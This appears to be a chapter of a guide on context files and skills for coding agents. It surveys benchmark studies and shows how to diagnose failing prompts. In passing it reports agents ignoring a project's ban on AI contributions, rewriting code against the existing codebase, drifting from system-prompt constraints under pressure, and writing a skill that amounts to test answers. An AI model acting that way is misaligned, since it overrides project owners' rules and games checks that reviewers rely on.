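The last prompt for the cancellation feature told the agent to run all the `Room` tests after each change and to leave existing tests alone unless the developer agreed. Rules like these apply to nearly every change in a project, and a developer who must type them each time will sometimes forget. Many projects therefore keep them in the repository, where the agent can find them. A context file holds guidance for every session, and a skill holds a procedure for one kind of job. Both are now very common, but in controlled tests most made little difference to whether an agent solved a task.

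### How the text reaches the model

A context file is a plain text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the top folder of a repository. The agent's program copies it into the prompt at the start of a session, and it stays there throughout, even when it is irrelevant to the request.

A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a one-line description and then the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. At first the model receives only the name and description. If they match the request, the agent opens the rest. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million public skills, with some duplicates. A typical SKILL.md had about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the skills they could download consisted of that one file.

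Suppose an agent needs a 1,200-token procedure in one session out of twenty. In a context file, the procedure adds 1,200 tokens to the prompt in every session. As a skill with a 40-token description, it adds an average of 40 + 1,200 / 20 = 100 tokens per session. But the agent may not open the skill when it should, so a rule that every change must follow is safer in the context file, while a procedure for changing the database is better as a skill. Anthropic similarly moved code-review instructions from Claude Code's system prompt into skills.

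### Success rates with and without a context file

The largest test of context files comes from Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*. They used the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories have no context files, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one. The developers' files averaged 641 words. The researchers also had each agent generate a context file with the command its maker recommends. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, and the table shows the percentage it solved:

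| Agent and model | SWE-bench Lite, no file | SWE-bench Lite, generated file | New tasks, no file | New tasks, generated file | New tasks, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7 | 47.6 | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 31.1 | 32.4 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

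On average, generated files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite and two points on the new tasks. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant, but with so few tasks, a real gain of a few points could go undetected. Most of the gain from developers' files came from Qwen, the weakest model, and the other three pairs gained only half a point on average. But developers' files beat generated ones by about four points, a difference that would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

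The files had a clearer effect on cost. Generated files made a task 20% more expensive on SWE-bench Lite and 23% more expensive on the new tasks, and developers' files added about 19%. These are averages, and the increase varied widely between models. With developers' files, GPT-5.2's cost per task rose 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54, while Claude Code's rose 13%, from $1.15 to $1.30.

The extra cost came from agents following the instructions, which led them to run more tests and to search and read more files. File length doesn't explain it, since longer files didn't cost noticeably more than short ones. When a context file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. GPT-5.2 also wrote about 20% more reasoning tokens with developers' files. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from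 the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks dropped from $0.47 to $0.37 and its success rate barely changed.

Codebase overviews, which many guides recommend, were of little use. Nearly all the context files that Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Qwen generated included one, but agents didn't reach the relevant code in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the text was already in its prompt. An agent can list folders and search for names by itself, so an overview mostly repeats what the agent would soon find.

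The value of a file also depends on what else the repository contains. When the researchers deleted all other documentation and reran the three cheaper agents, generated files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. This suggests that a generated file mainly summarises documents the agent could read anyway, and that it may help a project with no other documentation. Using a stronger model to write the file did not consistently improve results.

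The task descriptions may have left little for the files to add. A model had written each new task's description from the original change, with steps to reproduce a bug or a precise specification of a feature. Rewriting SWE-bench issues this way raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 57.0% to 70.8% without any context file. But vague requests alone don't seem to make generated files useful. With the original issues, the files lowered GPT-5.2's score by two points and raised Qwen's by two.

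### Failures that a context file couldn't fix

Khatri tested whether it matters how the guidance reaches the agent. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the Codex agent attempted 17 with GPT-5.5, all from three Python projects. Each task ran three times without guidance, three times with the project's AGENTS.md always in the prompt, and three times with a set of pages that the agent could open when needed. The project's own tests decided whether a run passed. Over 288 runs, the success rates in percent were:

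| Agent | No guidance | Always in the prompt | Opened when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53.3 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Codex agent | 58.8 | 56.9 | 52.9 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The study could miss even a 30-point effect, so it mostly shows that context files didn't have a very large effect. The two ways of delivering guidance also differed in content. In two of the projects, the pages the agent could open on demand contained roughly ten and eighteen times as many words as AGENTS.md.

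The study is more informative about why guidance didn't help. Khatri examined runs that had failed only one to four tests, where one more fact seemed most likely to make the difference. In a compiler called opshin, an agent had found the rule it needed in the existing code but applied it incorrectly. In a Firebase library, the code needed to refresh a login token before it expired, but the agent's version refreshed it only after a request had failed. Khatri concluded that the agents lacked the skill to implement these changes and that no fact from a context file would have helped. In a follow-up, both agents attempted these two tasks again with and without the guidance, and the guidance never turned a failure into a pass.

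This explanation fits the opshin case better than the Firebase one. A team could write a design rule like "Refresh tokens before they expire" in a context file, and an agent that had it might have passed, but the real AGENTS.md didn't include it. Khatri leaves open whether guidance written for a particular kind of task would help, so the result applies only to ordinary context files.

The opshin file did change how Claude Code worked. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without guidance, the agent ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run. The average fell to 2.44 with the file in the prompt, and to 1.67 when the agent could open the guidance as needed. Claude Code's average time fell from about 45 minutes to 34, but the Codex agent's time didn't change. The finding comes from only a few tasks in one project, and Khatri noticed it after the experiment.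 Still, it has a simple explanation, because without a warning an agent can't know that a command is slow until it has run it.

### Faster runs on small changes

An earlier experiment, reported in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. The Codex agent worked on 124 small changes from ten repositories, each limited to 100 lines and five files, both with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 28.6%, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. The median total token count, which is mostly tokens the model reads, rose by about 1%.

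Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the changes were correct. They inspected 50 tasks to check that the agent had made a real attempt, which rules out empty answers but not wrong ones. An agent can also finish sooner by giving up on a difficult detail.

This is hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found, because both experiments ran the Codex agent with a version of GPT-5.2. Lulla and colleagues suggest that the files saved the agent from exploring the repository, but Gloaguen and colleagues recorded more exploration with a context file. Khatri attributes the savings to the mechanics of larger prompts, which can't explain why the agent wrote less and finished faster. The choice of files and tasks may better explain the difference. Lulla and colleagues kept only repositories whose files covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose, and they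 excluded large changes. A short, informative file could well speed up a ten-line fix and still lead to extra testing on a bigger job, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Two benchmarks of skills with opposite results

Tests of skills disagree even more. In SkillsBench, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 points, and every one of the 18 combinations of agent and model improved. Han and colleagues tested 98 public skills in 3,920 pairs of runs, and the average score went from 76.6% to 76.9%. Both compared the same task with and without the skill, but almost everything else about the designs differed:

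| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | From the top quarter by quality, checked by reviewers | Public skills from a marketplace, not selected for quality |
| Tasks | 87 pieces of real work in eight fields, submitted by contributors | Ten software tasks per skill, written by a model |
| Task description | Written by a person, without naming the skill | Had to contain everything the agent needed |
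| Access to the skill | The agent had to find and open it | Loaded in full at the start |
| Score | Passes only if every test passes | Share of checks passed |

Task selection in the first benchmark favoured skills. Contributors had to submit work that was significantly easier with a skill, and reviewers rejected tasks on which it made no measurable difference. The 16.6-point gain therefore shows how much a good skill can help with a task that needs it, but doesn't predict the effect of using a skill for ordinary work. Li and colleagues describe their setting as optimistic. The benchmark's skills were also better than public ones, averaging 10.1 on their 12-point quality scale compared with 6.2.

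Han and colleagues built their benchmark from the skills instead. A model read each skill and wrote ten tasks to exercise it in a real repository, and the researchers kept tasks whether or not the skill helped. The task descriptions couldn't reveal the skill's methods, but they had to specify the files, required behavior and edge cases fully enough for an agent to finish without hidden knowledge. Agents without the skill already passed three quarters of the checks, which left less room for the skill to help.

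A flood-risk task in SkillsBench shows how much can depend on one missing piece of knowledge. The agent had to identify flooded stations from river measurements. Without a skill, agents improvised statistics and succeeded in 1.9% of runs. A skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method (the Log-Pearson Type III distribution) and the functions that compute it raised success to 68.5%. The skill would probably have added much less if the task description had named the method.

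Subject matter explains part of the gap. The largest gains in SkillsBench were in natural science, at 28.8 points, while its 16 software tasks gained 11.6, still far more than 0.3. Scoring can also widen the gap. If a skill helps an agent pass the last of ten checks, the success rate for that task rises from 0% to 100%, while the share of checks passed rises by ten points. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributes. The situation of a developer who downloads a public skill for ordinary programming is probably closer to the second benchmark, and that of a team that writes down a specialist's method is probably closer to the first.

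### A skill that helped and a skill that hurt

Han and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only six of the 98 skills, four positive and two negative. With 98 tests at the usual 5% level, about five would be significant by chance even if no skill had any effect. The two largest effects are more convincing than the count, because each is in the same direction with all four combinations of agent and model.

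The most helpful skill was viper-configuration, which raised the average score by 17.7 points, from 59.6% to 77.3%. It covers Viper, a library that Go programs use to read settings from files and environment variables. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 without the skill. In one task, settings in environment variables had to override those in a file. Without the skill, the agent wrote its own parser for the file, missed the environment variables and passed 26.7% of the checks. With the skill, it used Viper's functions instead and passed 93.3%.

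The skill worked because it connected a requirement to a specific tool that agents often overlooked. The task requirements were written with Viper in mind, so one sentence naming the library might have produced part of the gain. But agents with the skill also followed the library's usual steps more consistently, and naming the library might not have ensured that.

The most harmful skill was asyncio-patterns, a guide to writing Python programs that handle several operations at once. It lowered the average score from 83.2% to 66.2%, with scores falling on eight of its ten tasks. Han and colleagues attribute this to broad guidance that suited the tasks poorly, but they don't trace the failures step by step as they did for Viper.

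They do trace the harm from another skill, github-actions-templates, when Claude Code used it with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The request named four workflow files to create in `ci/`. The skill contained a template for the same kind of file, but with `.github/workflows/` as its location. Without the skill, the agent put the files in `ci/` and passed all 16 checks. With it, the agent put them under `.github/workflows/` and failed 14. The template was accurate and relevant, but it matched the job so closely that the agent copied its location as well as its content.

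The same mistake contributed to many of the worst results. In 118 pairs, the run with the skill scored at least 50 points lower than the run without it, and in 39 of those pairs, the files from the run with the skill were missing or in the wrong place. Similarly, worked examples from another project led models to copy the wrong function signature.

Whether a skill helps also depends on what the agent already does. The vitest-unit-testing skill raised the score of the Codex agent with GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points. With the skill, the agent installed the project's test tools in all ten tasks, up from four, and could run its tests. The other combinations of agent and model already installed the tools in nine or ten tasks without the skill and showed no consistent gain from it.

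Skills are therefore worth testing with the agent and model that will use them. With the same model, 40 of the 98 skills helped in the Codex agent and hurt in Claude Code, or the reverse. But many of these reversals are probably random, because each task ran only once with the skill and once without it, and most effects were close to zero.

### Skills that agents write for themselves

An agent can write its own skills, and Li and colleagues tested whether these could replace the ones that people had selected. An agent first studied each task and wrote skills without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows success rates in percent:

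| Agent and model | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Selected skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex agent, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

In all three cases the agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Li and colleagues examined the records of 12 runs with unusually large differences. Some agents never opened the skills. In Claude Code, the two agents worked one after the other in the same environment, and in one task the first used up the run before the second produced anything. In another task, a generated skill gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a conversion script. The second agent ran the script without checking it and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The test's designers later accepted answers in millimetres, so this example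 is less clear-cut.

These explanations are incomplete. If the Codex agent and Gemini CLI often ignored the skills, their scores should have stayed near the level without skills, yet they dropped by more than 11 points. Missing runs can explain only one to three of those points. The experiment also didn't test the more natural procedure, in which an agent finishes a job, writes down what it learned and has a developer correct the result.

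The clearest success came from a skill that Claude Code wrote for a website repair task. The skill listed the faulty components and every element that the tests would check, so it was effectively a set of answers for that one website and would be of little use on another. A skill that an agent writes about one task needs testing on different tasks before a team relies on it.

### Four kinds of context in single prompts

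Coding agents gather much of their context themselves. To compare kinds of context more directly, Hu and colleagues put each into a single prompt and tested it on one task. They showed code generation problems with explained solutions, code to summarise with summaries from the same project, proposed changes with complete review discussions, and patches with one correct and one incorrect patch for comparison. These are some of the main results:

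| Context added | Task | Model | Measure | Without (%) | With (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with explanations | Code generation | DeepSeek-V3 | pass@1 | 73.9 | 78.0 |
| One summary from the same project | Summarisation | GPT-OSS-120B | BLEU | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Five review discussions | Accepting or rejecting a change | Qwen3-Max | Accuracy | 58.2 | 76.9 |
| One correct and one incorrect patch | Judging whether a patch is correct | DeepSeek-V3 | Accuracy | 61.5 | 74.5 |

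In code generation, DeepSeek-V3 benefited only when the solutions came with explanations. It scored 72.3% with the same solutions unexplained, slightly worse than with no solutions. Three of the other four models gained mostly from the solutions themselves. GPT-OSS-120B's score, for example, rose from 61.0% to 70.1% with unexplained solutions and to 73.1% with explained ones. For summaries, the examples mainly improved the wording. GPT-OSS-120B's BLEU score more than tripled, but its score on a metric designed to compare meaning rose only from 86.0% to 88.0%. One summary from the project was enough, and most scores fell as the researchers added more. A context file that describes a team's comment style could therefore include a single good example.

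The review result may reflect how often each project rejects changes, even though it looks like the strongest case for showing a model how a team makes decisions. The discussions in each prompt came from the same project, so they could have shown the model that rate as well as how the project's reviewers reason. Some projects accepted or rejected nearly everything, including PyTorch, which had rejected 476 of 485 changes, and ESLint, which had accepted all 161. Always guessing a project's more common verdict would be right 87% of the time, better than any of the models. A fairer test would use equal numbers of accepted and rejected changes from each project.

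For patches, pairing a correct example with an incorrect one worked best with all five models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.9% with only a correct example and 69.3% with only an incorrect one. The pair also contained twice as many examples, so its better results don't show that the contrast between them helped.

Hu and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.7% across the four tasks, but this figure combines measures that have no common unit. For each task, they averaged all the measures into one score and compared the scores with and without context. In code review, Qwen3-Max's mean of accuracy and three related measures rose from 59.7 to 79.2, a gain of 19.5 points, or 33%. BLEU in the table rose by 14.8 points, which was a 265% gain because the model's starting score was so low. An average that mixes working programs, similar wording and correct verdicts doesn't predict how much context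 will help with any one of them.

### What the experiments didn't measure

Most context files exist partly to make an agent's code fit the project, but the experiments hardly tested that. Their scores came from tests that run the code, and these usually pass whether or not a function has the right name or sits in the right layer of the program. Gloaguen and colleagues also edited 25 of their 138 sets of tests to accept more solutions, for example by no longer requiring the exact text of an error message. These edits make the comparison of working code fairer, but they also mean an agent gets no credit for matching a project's wording.

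The same team did find that agents use the tools a context file names, so they plausibly follow style rules too. None of the experiments on context files and skills measured whether the code was easier to maintain, how long people took to review it, how many corrections they asked for, or how often they had to repeat an instruction in a later session. A context file that saves a reviewer ten minutes per change could be worth a 20% higher model bill and still show no benefit in these studies.

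Gloaguen and colleagues and Khatri also used only Python projects, and models know Python's usual tools well from training. A context file would have more to add in a C++ project with its own build system. The evidence therefore supports removing guidance the agent doesn't need, but it doesn't show that a project can do without any guidance.

### What to put in a context file and what to put in a skill

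Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting a context file to requirements that the README and the code don't already make clear. For the booking project, it might look like this:

```
- Run one test class with: ./gradlew test --tests RoomTest
  The full suite takes 25 minutes. Run it once, before finishing
  a change that affects several classes.
- Build test rooms with roomWith and booked, as in RoomTest.java.
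- Don't edit files in generated/. Change booking.schema and run
  ./gradlew generateModel instead.
- Never store customers' names in log messages.
```

Each line contains something an agent would otherwise learn late or not at all. The first line could prevent the wasted test runs that Khatri observed. The second points to real tests instead of describing them, so it stays correct if the helpers change. The third prevents an edit that would work until someone regenerated the files. No ordinary test would catch a violation of the last line.

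A project guidance file doesn't need a list of folders, a description of what the project does or general advice such as "write clean code". An agent can find the first two quickly, and the third doesn't specify what to do differently. Instructions to test everything thoroughly need care, because agents will probably follow them even for a one-word change. Rules that a program can enforce, such as line length, are better left to an automatic formatter.

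A skill suits a procedure with several steps that only some jobs need:

```
---
name: change-booking-table
description: Add, rename or remove a column in the booking database.
  Not needed for changes that affect only Java classes.
---
1. Create the migration with scripts/new_migration.sh.
2. Write the upgrade and the steps that reverse it.
3. Run scripts/check_migration.sh, which tries both on a copy of
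   the test database.
4. If the check fails twice for the same reason, stop and show me
   the output.
```

If the request names other files or folders, use those.
```

The description matters most, because it determines whether the agent opens the skill. It covers when to use the procedure and when not to. In the ten tasks that gained most from skills, Li and colleagues often found working scripts with sensible defaults, exact file formats and descriptions that closely matched the job. Skills that did harm often prescribed an elaborate method for a simple problem or a tool that the agent couldn't debug. The fourth step and the last line of the example are meant to limit such harm, and the last line also addresses the mistake with the workflow folder.

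Short skills also did better than long ones. Tasks with skills in the shorter half by length gained about 20 points, while the five tasks with the longest skills gained 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained 10 points, compared with 18 or 19 for those with fewer. These comparisons are between different tasks, and harder tasks may need longer instructions, so the results don't prove that shortening a skill improves it. Still, they give a team little reason to install a large collection of skills in case some prove useful.

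Both kinds of file become outdated as a project changes. Jarmak advises maintaining context files the way one maintains configuration, and describes a skill library whose README gave three different totals for its skills. A wrong total is harmless, but an outdated build command in a context file can mislead the agent in every session. It is easiest to correct the file in the same change that alters the command.

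A team can check whether a guidance file helps by having the agent redo some recent changes with and without it, as with any other prompt. Besides running the tests, the team should count broken project rules and the comments a reviewer would make, because the published experiments couldn't detect improvements in these. If removing a line affects none of these measures over enough runs, the team can delete it. A warning about a rare but serious mistake is an exception, because the agent may never encounter a situation where it could make that mistake in a few dozen ordinary tasks.

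## Finding out why a prompt fails

A failing test shows that the code is wrong, but not what to change in the prompt. The prompt may lack a fact, or the model may have misinterpreted the request, ignored an instruction, or been unable to do the work. Finding the cause first is worthwhile because adding more instructions helps with some of these problems and makes others worse.

### Four tests on one failing task

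Suppose the booking project needs refunds. A customer paid 10,000 cents for three seats and cancels two of them a few days before the event. The prompt contains the team's 20 coding rules and this request:

```
Add int refundCents(int seats) to Booking. It returns what the
customer gets back for cancelling that many seats. Follow our
refund policy and the coding rules below.
```

The test expects 3,333 cents, but the model's method returns 6,666. A developer can look for the cause in this order:

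1. Look for missing information, add it and rerun. The prompt mentions a refund policy without including it, so the model assumed a full refund. The developer adds "In the last week before the event, customers get half the price back", and the method now returns 5,000.

2. Ask the model to restate the request before it writes any code. Asked what the customer gets back for two of three seats, it answers "half of the 10,000 cents paid". It took "the price" to mean the price of the whole booking. The developer changes the policy to "half the price of the cancelled seats", and the method returns 3,333.

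3. Cut the other instructions. The test passes, but the method calculates with `double`, and one of the coding rules requires whole cents. The model can quote this rule when asked, so the rule wasn't missing. The developer reruns the prompt with only the request, the policy and this rule. If the model now uses whole cents, the other rules were getting in the way, and restoring them a few at a time shows which. If it still uses `double`, the rule needs clearer wording or an automatic check.

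4. Supply everything the step needs and see whether it still fails. A new test cancels the three seats one at a time and expects 1,666, 1,667 and 1,667 cents, which add up to half the price. The method returns 1,666 each time, so the customer loses two cents. The developer gives the model these amounts and the calculation: work out the total refund due so far, round it down, and subtract what the customer has already received. If it still fails, the team needs a stronger model, a tested helper function or a smaller step.

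A current model would probably get that last calculation right, but the procedure is the same for harder ones. The developer should run each version several times, because identical prompts can give different results. A restatement is imperfect evidence because a model can describe a request correctly and then write code that contradicts it, or the extra reasoning can fix the answer by itself. Cutting rules also shortens the prompt, so the developer can replace them with harmless text of the same length to see whether the number of rules or the length caused the problem.

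Developers can check a coding agent's session log to see whether it read the instruction. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects with rules about AI-written contributions. Without help, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the rule in the prompt worked well when the rule asked agents to disclose AI use, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance from 37% to 77%. It hardly worked when the rule prohibited AI contributions. Three agents never refused the work, and GPT-5.5 refused in at most 10% of runs. Missing information was therefore part of the problem with the disclosure rule, but agents that had been given the prohibition usually followed the user's request instead.

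### Too many instructions

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, added up to five style instructions to coding problems, such as a maximum line length or a limit on the branches in a function. A program checked each instruction. The table shows how often a model followed all of them on 1,140 everyday programming tasks, in percent:

| Model | One instruction | Three instructions | Five instructions |
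|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.8 | 64.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5 | 82.9 | 54.0 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 48.2 | 30.7 |

Most of this decline comes from compounding. If Claude 4 Opus followed each instruction independently 88.8% of the time, it would follow all five in about 55% of cases. The actual figure is eight percentage points lower, which could mean that the instructions interfered with each other or that the later ones were harder.

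The instructions also made the code less likely to work, although none of them concerned what it should do. Averaged over 31 models, pass@1 on these tasks fell by about 6% of its original value when one prompt contained all five instructions. It fell by about 9% when the model received them one at a time and revised its code after each, although the models then followed all five slightly more often. A developer who asks for style changes to working code should therefore rerun the tests.

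Not every constraint does harm. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o mini's average score was higher with the strongest format constraint (82.0%) than with none (78.1%). The model solved 82.9% of problems with its best single constraint and 73.2% with its worst combination of three, but these are the extremes.

Models' compliance falls most steeply as the list of instructions grows. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), three models each followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. With 20 instructions in a request for advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Compliance also fell for all three on code tasks, but GPT-5-mini followed 44% of those instructions and nearly matched Sonnet.

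These figures partly reflect instructions that contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22, and one of them, "output JSON", makes nine others impossible to follow. A random set of 20 includes the JSON instruction about 91% of the time, usually along with eight of those nine. A model that obeys it can then follow at most about 12 of the 20 instructions, or 60%, which is what Sonnet achieved. The contradictions can't explain the much lower scores of the other two models.

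Sonnet also rewrote each list once, grouping related instructions, merging duplicates and stating which instruction takes priority in a conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11 points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no clear difference to Sonnet's. Reordering the list without rewriting it barely helped the weaker models. Rewriting a long list this way is therefore most worthwhile for teams that use small, cheap models.

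There is no general limit on the number of rules a prompt can contain. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, replace words in meaningless text according to a list of rules. It could follow about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but a coding rule takes more judgement than swapping a word. Where possible, a program should check whether answers comply with the rules. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov cites, a language model judged that 66% of answers followed all ten instructions, while a program found that only 21% did.

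### Instructions that conflict

In real projects, conflicts often arise because someone changes the code without updating the documentation. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) confirmed 16 cases of contradictory instructions. In one project's file, one instruction was to put components in `packages/ui/components` and a later one was to create new components in `packages/components`, so no agent could follow both.

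An instruction file can also contradict the code. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` where the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and the Codex agent with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices.

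Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway, so asking it for a restatement wouldn't have revealed a misunderstanding. The Codex agent rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

One added sentence told the agents to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. With that sentence, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to training, in which models learn to rank instructions above text that tools return. This ranking protects them from malicious commands hidden in files, but because agents read existing code through a tool, they would rank that code below instructions too. The result fits this explanation, but Xu and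 Wu didn't test it by changing how the code reached the model.

The sentence would be wrong for a team that is replacing an old convention. In these projects the file was always out of date, but a new rule such as "Use logging in all new code" is meant to differ from the old code. It is safer to say which source takes priority for each convention that is changing.

Contradictory instructions do not always affect the result. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. In some runs, a second file prohibited comments inside functions. Compliance with the first rule was 64.1% with the contradiction and 63.7% without it. The first rule may have prevailed because it was more specific and came with a reason, an internal audit.

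### Long inputs and long sessions

McMillan also varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, and compliance stayed between 60% and 68%. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the bottom made no clear difference either. These results are compatible with the findings on long lists, because the extra lines were mostly background, while in the other experiments every added instruction applied to the same answer.

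The amount of work in a session seemed to matter more. Over 1,150 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one project, each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of including the comment by 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that complies 70% of the time on its first function would comply about 51% of the time on its fifteenth. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so the finding needs to be replicated. The kind of task made a larger difference. The agent complied 45% of the time when it reorganised existing code and 71% of the time when it built a new page.

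Compliance also declines over long conversations. Kutomanov's review cites SEQUOR, a 2026 test in which models had to follow a user's constraints for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several. In other studies in the review, repeating the requirements at the end of the prompt restored much of the lost compliance. A developer whose agent has stopped following a rule can therefore test the cause by repeating the rule or starting a new session. If either fixes the problem, the rule was clear enough but had lost influence as the conversation grew.

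Agents can also drift because something in the project conflicts with an instruction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that agents broke more of their system prompt's constraints over time under repeated pressure towards a competing value, such as security over convenience. Better initial instructions may not prevent a gradual decline. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), where agents repeatedly extended their own code, better prompts improved the first version but didn't stop the code from getting worse.

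Input length itself hurts performance, though it is hard to measure how much. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and found that they did worse with longer inputs even when they could find all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested models on code, using prompts of 64,000 tokens that included every file needed for a fix. Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 7% of 100 real issues and GPT-5-nano solved none. GPT-5-nano solved 31% when it worked as an agent that opened files step by step, usually with fewer than 30,000 tokens.

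The patch format probably explains part of that gap. With the long prompts, the models had to write a patch with exact line numbers, and many patches failed because the numbers were wrong, whereas an agent can edit the file directly. Raju and colleagues didn't test short prompts that required the same kind of patch, so their result doesn't show how much of the failure came from length.

More context can also help if it happens to include the right code. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tested how well models could predict a program's output from retrieved code. Increasing the context from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens raised Qwen-2.5-14B's score from 36.0% to 40.3%, but lowered the coding version's score from 40.4% to 37.8%.

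Longer inputs often come with harder problems. *WitnessGym* (2026) asked agents to write a test that exposes a bug. The Codex agent with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when little code ran before the bug appeared and in 52% when a lot did, but the longer cases also required it to reconstruct more steps. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), tasks that needed more dependent repairs were harder even among runs with similar context lengths. If trimming the prompt doesn't help, the developer should therefore try a smaller task.

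### Prompts for finding vulnerabilities in 2024

In 2024, almost no prompt made a useful difference to how well models found vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. *To Err is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on 386 vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects and the fixed version of each. The paper scored the models on balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model flagged vulnerable code and how often it cleared safe code. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

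The researchers tried a plain question, solved examples, examples that paired vulnerable code with its fix, and examples with reasoning steps taken from bug reports or from a static analyser, a tool that checks code without running it. The examples and reasoning steps slightly improved the best score of 11 models, but no combination of model and prompt beat guessing by more than five points. On average, the models gave the same answer for both versions of a function in 69.7% of pairs, got both right in 16.3%, and got both wrong in 14.0%.

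The researchers then looked for the cause with tests much like the four above. Shorter code didn't solve the problem, as the models scored only 42–67% on simple functions of about 25 lines. In 300 explanations, the models misread half of the array-bounds and null-pointer checks they discussed. Marking such checks in the prompt helped some models understand them, but the models still made mistakes in later steps. This is good evidence that the models lack a necessary skill.

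Vulnerabilities are also difficult for people to judge. In one example, Steenhoek and colleagues marked GPT-4 wrong for warning that a calculation could overflow a 32-bit integer. The largest values the code allows give 32,767 × 32,767 × 8, or about 8.6 billion, where 8 is the size of a pointer in bytes on most current computers. An unsigned 32-bit integer can hold only about 4.3 billion. With the 4-byte pointers of older computers, the result just fits.

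The second large test that year used PrimeVul, a dataset introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024). It includes pairs in which the vulnerable and fixed functions share at least 80% of their text. GPT-4's answers fell into these groups, in percent:

| Answers for the pair | Two worked examples | Chain of thought | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
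| Both correct | 5.1 | 12.9 | 22.7 |
| Both called vulnerable | 71.6 | 54.3 | 26.2 |
| Both called safe | 21.5 | 24.5 | 26.4 |
| Both wrong | 1.8 | 8.3 | 24.7 |

Chain of thought more than doubled the share of correct pairs, but the share was still lower than random guessing would produce. Random guessing gives different answers for the two functions in a pair about half the time. GPT-4 with worked examples did so in only 7% of pairs, because the two functions looked almost the same.

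Other common scores hide this weakness. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, a program that flags every function has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 score of 67%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o had an F1 score of 66% but classified both functions correctly in only 1% of pairs.

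### What changed by 2026

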